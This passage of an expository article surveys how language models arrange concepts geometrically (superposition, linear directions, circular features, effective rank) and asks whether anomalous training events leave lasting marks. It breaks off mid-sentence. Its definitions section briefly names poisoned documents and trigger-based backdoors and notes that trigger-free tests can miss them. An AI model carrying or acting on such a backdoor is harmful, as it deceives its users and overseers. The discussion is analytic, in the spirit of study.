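# The Geometry of Language Model Representations and Whether Training Anomalies Leave Lasting Marks

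## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Inside the network, each word becomes a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat these lists as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, where distances, angles and shapes carry much information about meaning. Training determines where the points lie. Most of the training text is ordinary, but text collected from the web also includes corrupted files, strings of characters that almost never recur, and a few deliberately planted pages.

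Suppose a language model trains on a few such documents early on, among billions of others, and then trains for a long time on ordinary text. Is anything inside it still different from what it would have been without those documents?

Training has no step meant to undo an earlier update, so a strange document could have a lasting effect, even though its tiny share of the data makes that seem unlikely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers released the data and checkpoints from every training stage. Their pool of web text held 9.7 billion documents after they removed duplicates. The smaller model, with 7 billion adjustable numbers, was trained on 5.93 trillion word pieces in batches of about 4.2 million, or roughly 1.4 million updates. A strange document of 1,000 word pieces would fill about one part in 4,200 of a single batch. If it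 came a tenth of the way through, more than 1.2 million updates without it would follow.

### From a sentence to a prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces language models with the example "So long and thanks for". A program first splits this text into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table inside the model supplies a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, each embedding has 4,096 entries.

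The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, so the vector at "for" also depends on "thanks" and "So long". A feedforward part then processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Jurafsky and Martin call this running sum by its usual name, the residual stream.

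The numbers that a layer computes for one token are its activations. A representation is the pattern of activations that stands for some input or concept, and the space in which activations are points is the latent space. A property of the input that the model represents, for instance that a phrase is a farewell, is a feature. (A model can hold more features than its vectors have entries by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.)

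After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "for" with a stored output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Write $f(x)$ for the final vector that the text $x$ produces and $g(y)$ for the output vector of token $y$. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up gives each token a score, its logit, and the probabilities follow from the scores:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

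In the textbook's illustration "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The weights are the adjustable numbers that a model multiplies its activations by. They stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations are computed anew for each input. A prompt can change a model's answers by changing its activations, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, anything the model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends. Any lasting effect of past training must therefore be in the weights, even if researchers first notice it elsewhere.

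### How training changes the weights

During training the true next token is known, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted it. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.5. A garbled document might continue with a token the model gave a one-in-a-million chance, which makes the loss nearly 14.

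The gradient records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way, and the learning rate sets how far. Many training runs also apply weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at every step. With learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and gradient $\nabla L$, a simple version of the update to the weights $\theta$ is

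$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L$$

In practice developers use optimizers that also rescale the gradient according to its recent history.

Values from real models show roughly how quickly weight decay shrinks a weight. The learning rate of the smaller Olmo 3 model rose to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell to a tenth of that by the end of the stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the earlier OLMo 2 model, lists a weight decay of 0.1 for one stage of its training. At the peak learning rate, that decay would remove 0.003% of a weight per step. A weight that received no other updates would shrink to about 37% of its size after about 33,000 steps, a small part of a run of 1.4 million. Most weights do receive other updates, which hold useful values in place. Both sets of developers also exempted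 the embeddings from weight decay, so it does not shrink the vector of a token that hardly ever appears.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The Olmo 3 developers followed it with 100 billion tokens of more selectively chosen text, heavy on mathematics and code, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The training after that is called post-training, and it usually has three parts.

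In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses, and the loss counts only the response. For example, the instruction "Finish this quotation: So long and thanks for" might be paired with the response "all the fish". In preference training, a person or another model chooses between two responses to the same instruction, perhaps "all the fish" over "all the shoes", and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the update makes those more likely. The rule could be a program that checks for the word "fish".

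These later stages differ from pretraining in ways that could affect whether an earlier change survives. They are far shorter, and in the OLMo 2 study, weight decay was zero during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so only gradient updates changed the weights.

### Anomalies, deformations, traces and persistence

A training anomaly is a training event far from the norm. The term covers some rather different things:

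- tokens that the training text rarely or never contains;
- a single example that the model finds very improbable;
- poisoned documents, which an attacker writes in order to implant some behaviour, often a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input);
- fine-tuning on a narrow and peculiar set of examples;
- loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training;
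- hardware errors, where a faulty chip returns a wrong number and the run carries on.

In the first four anomalies, the training data is unusual. A hardware error can corrupt an update even when the text is ordinary, and a loss spike may have either kind of cause.

A deformation is a change in the distances, angles or shapes of representations, beyond what a new random seed would cause. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. "Deformation" isn't an established technical term. Four papers on fine-tuning from 2026 use different phrases for related things: "representational drift" (*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*), "representational change" (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*), "representation-level reorganization"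 (*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*), and "representational rewriting" (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*). These phrases aren't interchangeable, because the papers use different measurements.

The word can also mislead by suggesting a dent in a sheet that was flat before. A model in training has no flat state to return to, because training on ordinary text moves the points at every step. Comparing the model before and after an anomaly therefore shows very little about the anomaly's effect. It is better to compare twin runs that are identical except for the anomaly. The OLMo 2 study came close to this design when it put a treated model and its control through post-training with the same settings.

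Swapping one harmless document for another would also make twin runs differ slightly, which is why the definition requires a larger difference than a new seed would produce. A real but small effect on a few inputs could fail this strict standard when a researcher averages over many inputs, so it helps to repeat the twin runs with several seeds and check whether the same difference recurs.

A trace is any measurable effect that remains from a past training event. The term is broader than deformation, since a model that still recites an odd sentence carries a trace of it whether or not the model's geometry has shifted. A trace persists if it survives a stated amount of later training that does not repeat its cause. The amount must be stated because surviving a thousand steps of fine-tuning is a much weaker claim than surviving a trillion tokens of pretraining. The cause must also be absent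 from the later training, because more copies of a strange page in the web crawl would renew the trace.

### Outputs, representations and weights

A trace can show up in a model's outputs, activations, or weights. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes functional similarity, which compares outputs, from representational similarity, which compares activations. One can change without the other, which a very small network is enough to demonstrate.

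*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses networks that consist only of two layers of weights. The output is $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$ and the hidden representation is $h = W_1 x$. Suppose the input is two numbers, $W_1$ copies them unchanged, and $W_2$ adds them. The inputs A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1) then give the outputs 1, 1 and 2. In the hidden layer, C is at distance 1 from both A and B.

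We can multiply the first hidden number by ten and have $W_2$ divide it by ten again. The outputs are still 1, 1 and 2, but the hidden points have moved to (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1). C is still at distance 1 from A but is now at distance 10 from B. The weights and the geometry have changed without affecting the network's behaviour. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ also preserves the outputs.

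The opposite case starts from the original network and changes $W_2$ so that it gives the second number a weight of 3. The outputs for B and C become 3 and 4, but the hidden points don't move.

Weights can also change without visibly affecting the hidden points or the outputs. If the network had a third input that was zero in every test, the weights leading from it could take any value, and the change would show only when that input wasn't zero. A backdoor is a rough analogue, since tests that lack the trigger can miss it.

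Representations and outputs are computed from the weights, so two models with the same weights can't differ in either on the same input, apart from rounding errors.

Language models are not linear, and the example might depend on linearity. Braun and colleagues checked a nonlinear case. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set.

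*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about the final layer of language models that turn a final vector into probabilities by the formula given earlier. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to everything, and their vectors use all the available dimensions, then one model's final vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. This already allows a good deal of freedom, since the tenfold stretch in the small network is one such transformation.

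If the probabilities are only nearly the same, even the linear relation can fail. Nielsen and colleagues prove this for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Their construction uses output vectors so long that nearly all the probability goes to a single token. One can then shuffle which output vector belongs to which token and move the final vectors to match. This changes how the vectors are arranged but keeps the same token most probable, so the probabilities barely change.

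The importance of this result is less clear, because the proof shows only that such pairs of models exist, not that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues did, however, find substantial dissimilarity between some image classifiers that performed about equally well. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also restricts the result by showing that when two models' logits are close, and not just their probabilities, there is a limit to how dissimilar their final vectors can be. Both papers deal only with the final vectors, so the question remains open for the middle layers.

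Weight decay may narrow the freedom further. Braun and colleagues prove that among all two-layer linear networks that fit the data equally well, those with the smallest total squared weights have the same table of similarities between hidden points, which the training data alone determine. In the small network above, the squared weights sum to 4 before the stretch and to about 102 after it, so weight decay would push the stretched version towards smaller, more even weights and shrink the lopsided distances. If large models behave similarly, a deformation that the predictions don't need should fade under enough training with weight decay. A deformation might persist if it helps to predict even a few rare inputs, or if it arises in a training stage without weight decay.

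## How concepts are arranged inside a language model

The two-number network in the previous section was easy to interpret because each hidden number copied an input. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, and nobody decided in advance what any of them should mean. Before researchers can say that an anomaly has deformed the space these numbers define, they need some idea of what its directions and angles represent.

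### Concepts as directions

Most research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the latent space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write this as a sum. If the features in some text have strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$, the activation is

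$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \cdots$$

The features can be complicated functions of the text, such as whether a remark is sarcastic. Only the step from feature strengths to activations is linear. Elhage and colleagues think representing features as directions suits neural networks because their layers mostly multiply and add, so the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step.

A common way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. To find a direction for French, a researcher could run a few hundred French sentences and their English translations through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the English average from the French average. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as their topics, mostly cancels out. If the French sentences were also more formal, though, the result would mix French with formality.

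The researcher can then add the direction to the model's activations and see whether the output becomes more French. At the final layer, the formula for next-token probabilities gives the effect exactly. Adding $\alpha v$ to the final vector $f(x)$ raises the logit of token $y$ by $\alpha\, v\cdot g(y)$, so the odds between two tokens become

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y')} = \frac{p(y)}{p(y')}\,\exp\big(\alpha\, v\cdot (g(y)-g(y'))\big)$$

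Suppose $v\cdot(g(\text{merci})-g(\text{thanks}))$ is 0.5. Adding $4v$ then multiplies the odds of "merci" over "thanks" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A change at an earlier layer passes through later nonlinear layers, so researchers have to measure its effect.

Researchers had used "linear" to mean that matched pairs of words differ by parallel vectors, that a small classifier trained on the activations (a probe) can detect the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proved connections between these meanings. It also pointed out that some of the transformations described in the previous section, which leave every prediction unchanged, turn a right angle between two concepts into a narrow one. The paper therefore proposed a way of measuring angles that makes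 two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is French and whether it refers to a woman. An angle means little unless researchers state how they measured it, and a comparison of twin runs has to use the same method for both.

### Circles and curves

A single direction suits a concept that can be more or less present, but it works poorly for the days of the week, since a straight line would put Sunday six steps from Monday though the two days are adjacent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year roughly in circles.

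A circle takes up two dimensions. If day number $k$ sits at $(\cos(2\pi k/7), \sin(2\pi k/7))$, neighboring days are about 51° apart, including Sunday and Monday, and "two days from Monday" becomes a turn of about 103°. Engels and colleagues asked the models questions of this kind and moved the internal point around the circle while the models computed their answers. The answers changed to match the point's new position, which is better evidence that the models use the circle than seeing the circle in a plot.

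Quantities with many values can lie along more elaborate curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), by Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, and its representations of the different counts lie along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. This is a compromise between a short straight line, on which counts of 40 and 41 would be hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count, which would use many dimensions. The winding curve gives neighbouring counts similar vectors and keeps distant ones well apart.

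These shapes need not contradict the linear representation hypothesis. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, whether features are one-dimensional matters less than whether they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. A day of the week could then be one term in the sum above, represented by a point in a plane instead of a multiple of one arrow. The number of dimensions still affects how to look for deformations, because a researcher who tracked only one direction could miss that an anomaly had flattened a circle.

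### Whether token embeddings form a smooth surface

A small enough piece of a circle looks almost straight, and a small enough piece of a sphere looks almost flat. Mathematicians call shapes with this property manifolds, and much research assumes that representations lie on or near one. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption on the token embeddings of four open models.

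The test counts each token's neighbours within a given radius. If points are evenly scattered, doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block. In general the count grows as $r^d$, where $r$ is the radius and $d$ the dimension, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius gives a straight line with slope $d$. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope was about 53. If the slope changes abruptly as the radius grows, the neighbourhood either isn't a smooth surface or curves very sharply.

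Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser assumption, which allows a neighbourhood to have a lower dimension further out than close up. The slope may then fall but should never rise. The table gives the number of tokens that failed each test.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Slope changes | Slope rises, small radius | Slope rises, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
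| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed the first test. Those failures are enough to reject the idea that the whole vocabulary lies on a single gently curved surface. They don't settle how the other tokens are arranged, because passing the test doesn't show that a neighbourhood is smooth. The method also involves some judgement, because Robinson and colleagues chose the range of radii by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

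The irregular tokens in GPT-2 can appear only at the beginning of words, and nearly all of those in Pythia are fragments with little meaning of their own. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, so vocabulary alone can't explain which tokens are irregular. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities come from words with several meanings and others from the training process. Their test can't distinguish these causes, so an irregular token alone is not evidence of a training anomaly. They also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses, but leave that experiment to future work.

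### Fitting more features than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model could probably use far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues showed how superposition gets around the limit in networks small enough to draw. Their network squeezes a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$ and then tries to recover the original:

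$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU is a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The offset $b$ is adjustable and can be zero for now.

Take three features and two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with arrows of length 1 at 120° to one another:

$$W_1 = (1, 0), \quad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

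The cosine of the angle between each pair is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, $h$ is simply $(1, 0)$. Multiplying $h$ by each of the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, because features that are absent appear to have a strength. ReLU sets both to zero and the recovery is perfect. Things go wrong when several features are active together:

| Feature strengths | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
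|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two equally strong features each come out at half strength. A weak feature disappears next to a strong one, and all three together cancel out completely.

How much this matters depends on how often the features occur. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then only about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%. The triangle therefore works well for rare (or "sparse") features but poorly for common ones.

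Without ReLU there would be no reason to use it at all. Elhage and colleagues give the loss of a purely linear version as a penalty for features that it fails to represent plus a penalty for overlaps. With equal importance, it is

$$L \sim \sum_i \left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The triangle has no penalty of the first kind, but each of its six ordered pairs adds 0.25, for a total penalty of 1.5. Dropping the third feature and keeping the other two perpendicular gives a total penalty of only 1. Shortening the triangle's arrows can reduce its penalty to 1 at best.

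With five features in two dimensions, the trained network used a different arrangement at each level of sparsity. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones as perpendicular arrows and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so they interfere positively, which ReLU alone doesn't remove. The network used a slightly negative offset $b$ to push these small false readings below zero, and made its arrows longer to compensate for the offset.

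The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/64, or 0.016. Small overlaps still add up. If 100 unrelated features were active at once with equal strength, their random interference with another feature would typically be about ten times the interference from one feature, or 0.16.

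Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for superposition in four families of open language models. Their toy model predicted that, when all features overlap, the average squared overlap would shrink in inverse proportion to the model's width, and the language models matched this prediction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and measured the output vectors. Their result therefore shows that a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens overlaps in a few thousand dimensions, but it is much weaker evidence about concepts in the middle layers.

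### Narrow angles and wrong answers

In the triangle, errors arise when overlapping features are active together. Many ordinary questions require a model to combine concepts, and *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the angles between concepts predict which combinations will cause errors.

One of their tasks uses questions such as when the author of *1984* was born. A model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet fail to put the two facts together. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model answered both halves correctly. They recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token of each half and computed the overlap between the two, without using the combined question. Their score for a set $S$ of directions $a_i$ is

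$$CI = \max_{i\in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S,\, j\neq i}\left|\cos(a_i,a_j)\right|$$

which for two vectors is half the absolute value of their cosine. Opposite directions therefore count as badly as identical ones. This fits the triangle, where negative overlap did no harm to a single active feature but halved the strength of two.

The raw vectors clustered by type of prompt, and this clustering largely determined the angles between them, so Lu and colleagues first subtracted each cluster's average. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on the combined questions then fell steadily as overlap rose. When they grouped the questions by overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855. Grouping averages away much of the noise, so the correlation is probably weaker for single questions. The pattern was similarly strong in OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B.

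The same approach worked for facts in other languages. Here the score compared a model's vector for a fact in English with the main directions along which text in the target language varies. This score predicted errors better than the baseline for every language in two Llama models. It failed for Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B, possibly because that model's bilingual training lets it represent facts directly in Chinese.

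It is less clear that the narrow angles cause the errors. Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on artificial commands such as "jump twice", controlling which combinations the models saw. Overlap predicted failures in these models too, and neither command length nor the training statistics they checked explained the result. They could not control the larger models' training in this way, so a rare fact in those models might have a poorly separated vector but be more prone to error for some other reason.

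The harm from an overlap also depends on how a model uses the features. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) combines the angle between two features with how they are used together across the data. Two features can overlap with little interference if they are rarely active or only weakly correlated, and some correlated features may benefit from overlapping. If an anomaly narrowed the angle between two concepts, errors would be most likely in questions that need both.

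### The dispute over neurons

Each neuron in the feedforward part of a layer computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number back to the stream. Researchers had long known that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated inputs. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation, since a network with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large collection.

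*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Its author, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first introduced superposition to many researchers. In that circuit, an image model seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Re-examination showed that nothing later in the network read that combination of neurons. The same model's last layer had seemed almost uninterpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret.

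Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as its two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from a neuron's job expanding to related patterns. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

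Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire followed with more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

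Support also came from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

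A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why judging neurons by their inputs and judging them by their outputs can lead to different conclusions. It fires in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. It looks polysemantic based on its inputs, but in both cases it adds the name "John".

The 1% figure relies on the Jacobian lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Roughly, it estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the words the model later produces, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy positions can corrupt this average. The lens might also miss contributions that don't correspond to any particular word, so the true share of mixed contributions could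 be higher.

The main challenge so far is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Understanding any one prediction could therefore require reading a very large number of neurons, though this doesn't refute the claim that each neuron has one main job.

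Even if the neurons are free of superposition, it may be present elsewhere in the model. By those figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all connected through a residual stream that is only thousands of numbers wide. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfectly understood features would have to pass through the narrow residual stream, which would create spurious connections between them.

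Linsefors also doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile for a model. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence that models do correct them. A model that filters out interference must respond differently to disturbances along feature directions than to those in other directions, and the study measures this difference.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing, which the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against. Suppose two neurons represent one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons help represent both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Cammarata's findings are strong evidence against the idea that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, but much weaker evidence about whether directions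 in the residual stream overlap.

### How far a strange update could spread

The dispute matters here because of what happens to a layer's weights when a model trains on a strange document. Suppose part of a layer computes $y = Wh$ from activations $h$, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. A plain gradient step changes $W$ by $-\eta\,\delta h^{T}$. For a different input with activations $h'$, the output then changes by

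$$\Delta y' = -\eta\,(h\cdot h')\,\delta$$

If $h$ and $h'$ are equally long, the change on the other input is the change on the strange document times the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $h'$. If they are perpendicular, the other input sees no change. If the cosine is 0.016, the change on the other input is 1.6% as large as the change on the strange document.

Updating weights that read from the residual stream is therefore likely to have small side effects on unrelated concepts, whichever side is right about neurons. The side effects should be larger where concepts' vectors overlap more, and the clusters that Lu and colleagues had to subtract suggest where that happens. A model's raw vectors for prompts of the same type have much in common, so an update on a garbled table might affect other tables more than it affects poetry.

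For weights that carry the neurons' outputs, $h$ is the list of neuron activations, and the dispute matters here. A strange document could disturb almost anything if neurons mixed concepts arbitrarily, but the side effects should fall mainly on related concepts if most neurons have one main function. Some surprising links would remain. For example, an update to the "John" neuron's output during training on text about password cracking could also affect its output on text about the Gospel of John. Each token uses 21.5% of neurons, so even if the selection were random, two tokens would share about 60,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model, although many of the resulting small effects would cancel.

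Elhage and colleagues used their toy network to test a case close to that of one oddly distributed feature. They started with five equally common features arranged in a pentagon and changed how often one of them occurred. When it became more common, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, until at about 2.5 times rarer than the rest the pentagon collapsed. The other four features then formed two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare one. These effects should be much weaker in a large model, because in two dimensions every feature has to overlap with others. But the experiment also gives one reason to think an arrangement could outlast its cause. Gradient descent had trouble moving between the pentagon and the pairs, and it often settled in the worse of the two.

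## How training data gives the arrangement its shape

In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, changing how often one feature occurred rearranged the other four. Frequencies are far more uneven in real text, where a few words such as "the" make up a large share of the total and most words are rare. Words also appear together in patterns that reflect their meanings. These statistics account for much of a language model's geometry and give some idea of which parts a single strange document could disturb.

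### How widely representations spread

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked how the overall spread of representations changed during training. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through a model and recorded the final vector at each passage's last token. They then subtracted the average vector and measured how much the vectors varied in different directions.

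The calculation finds the axis along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular axis along which they vary most after that, and so on. The variances along these axes, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and together they form its spectrum. If $p_i$ is axis $i$'s share of the total variance, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

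The effective rank is 4 when four axes each hold a quarter of the variance. If one axis holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each, it falls to about 1.2, although the points still occupy four dimensions.

Li and colleagues also measured how quickly the spectrum decays. In language models the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$ the tenth axis has a tenth of the first axis's variance, and with $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth. Spectra that decay faster usually have a lower effective rank.

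Rotating all the points leaves both numbers unchanged, but stretching them does not. In the two-number network from the first section, multiplying the first hidden number by ten cuts the effective rank of the points A, B and C from 1.75 to 1.04, while the outputs stay the same. So a change in effective rank doesn't by itself show that a model behaves differently.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

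Li and colleagues applied these measures to OLMo 2 and to Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

The initial collapse came while the learning rate was still rising. An OLMo 2 checkpoint from this period produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold. During this expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble those of a simple lookup program, and the resemblance peaked near the end. The program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and predicts what followed it there. About 89% of those runs were five tokens or shorter, so the resemblance mostly reflects memory for short phrases. During the compression that followed, variance became concentrated in fewer directions, and the models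 improved sharply at trivia questions.

The pattern doesn't depend on one research group's methods. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same drop, recovery and late fall in Pythia-1.4B with a different measure of dimension. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) found the expansion and compression in a model with 254 million parameters. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that the main directions of Pythia's output vectors moved most very early in training, between steps 128 and 512 out of 143,000, though the 1-billion-parameter model also had an anomaly at step 116,000.

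To look for a cause, Li and colleagues analysed a small network that maps its inputs linearly to vectors and then predicts a class, standing in for the next token. The network reproduced all three phases when some classes were more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were classes. The common classes separated first. The vectors then spread out as predictions for those classes became more confident, which raised the effective rank. The rare classes separated last and had to reuse existing directions. Because each direction grew in proportion to its existing strength, the strongest one took up most of the new information and the effective rank fell. Compression did not occur when the classes were equally common or the vectors had enough dimensions.

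This makes uneven token frequencies a plausible cause in real models, but doesn't establish that they are the cause. The analysis also assumes that learning from one example doesn't change the predictions for another, so it leaves out any side effects a strange document might have on similar ones.

Post-training changes the spectrum again. In a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning steadily raised the effective rank, preference training raised it further, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered it. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, but the changes in rank are another reason to compare twin runs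 at the same stage of training.

### Why representations crowd into a cone

Subtracting the average vector hides another property of these spaces. In many models the activations all point in roughly similar directions, as if they lay inside a narrow cone, and researchers call this anisotropy. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared vector $c$ and an individual part $u$, where the individual parts are equally long and perpendicular to $c$ and to one another. The cosine between any two activations is then

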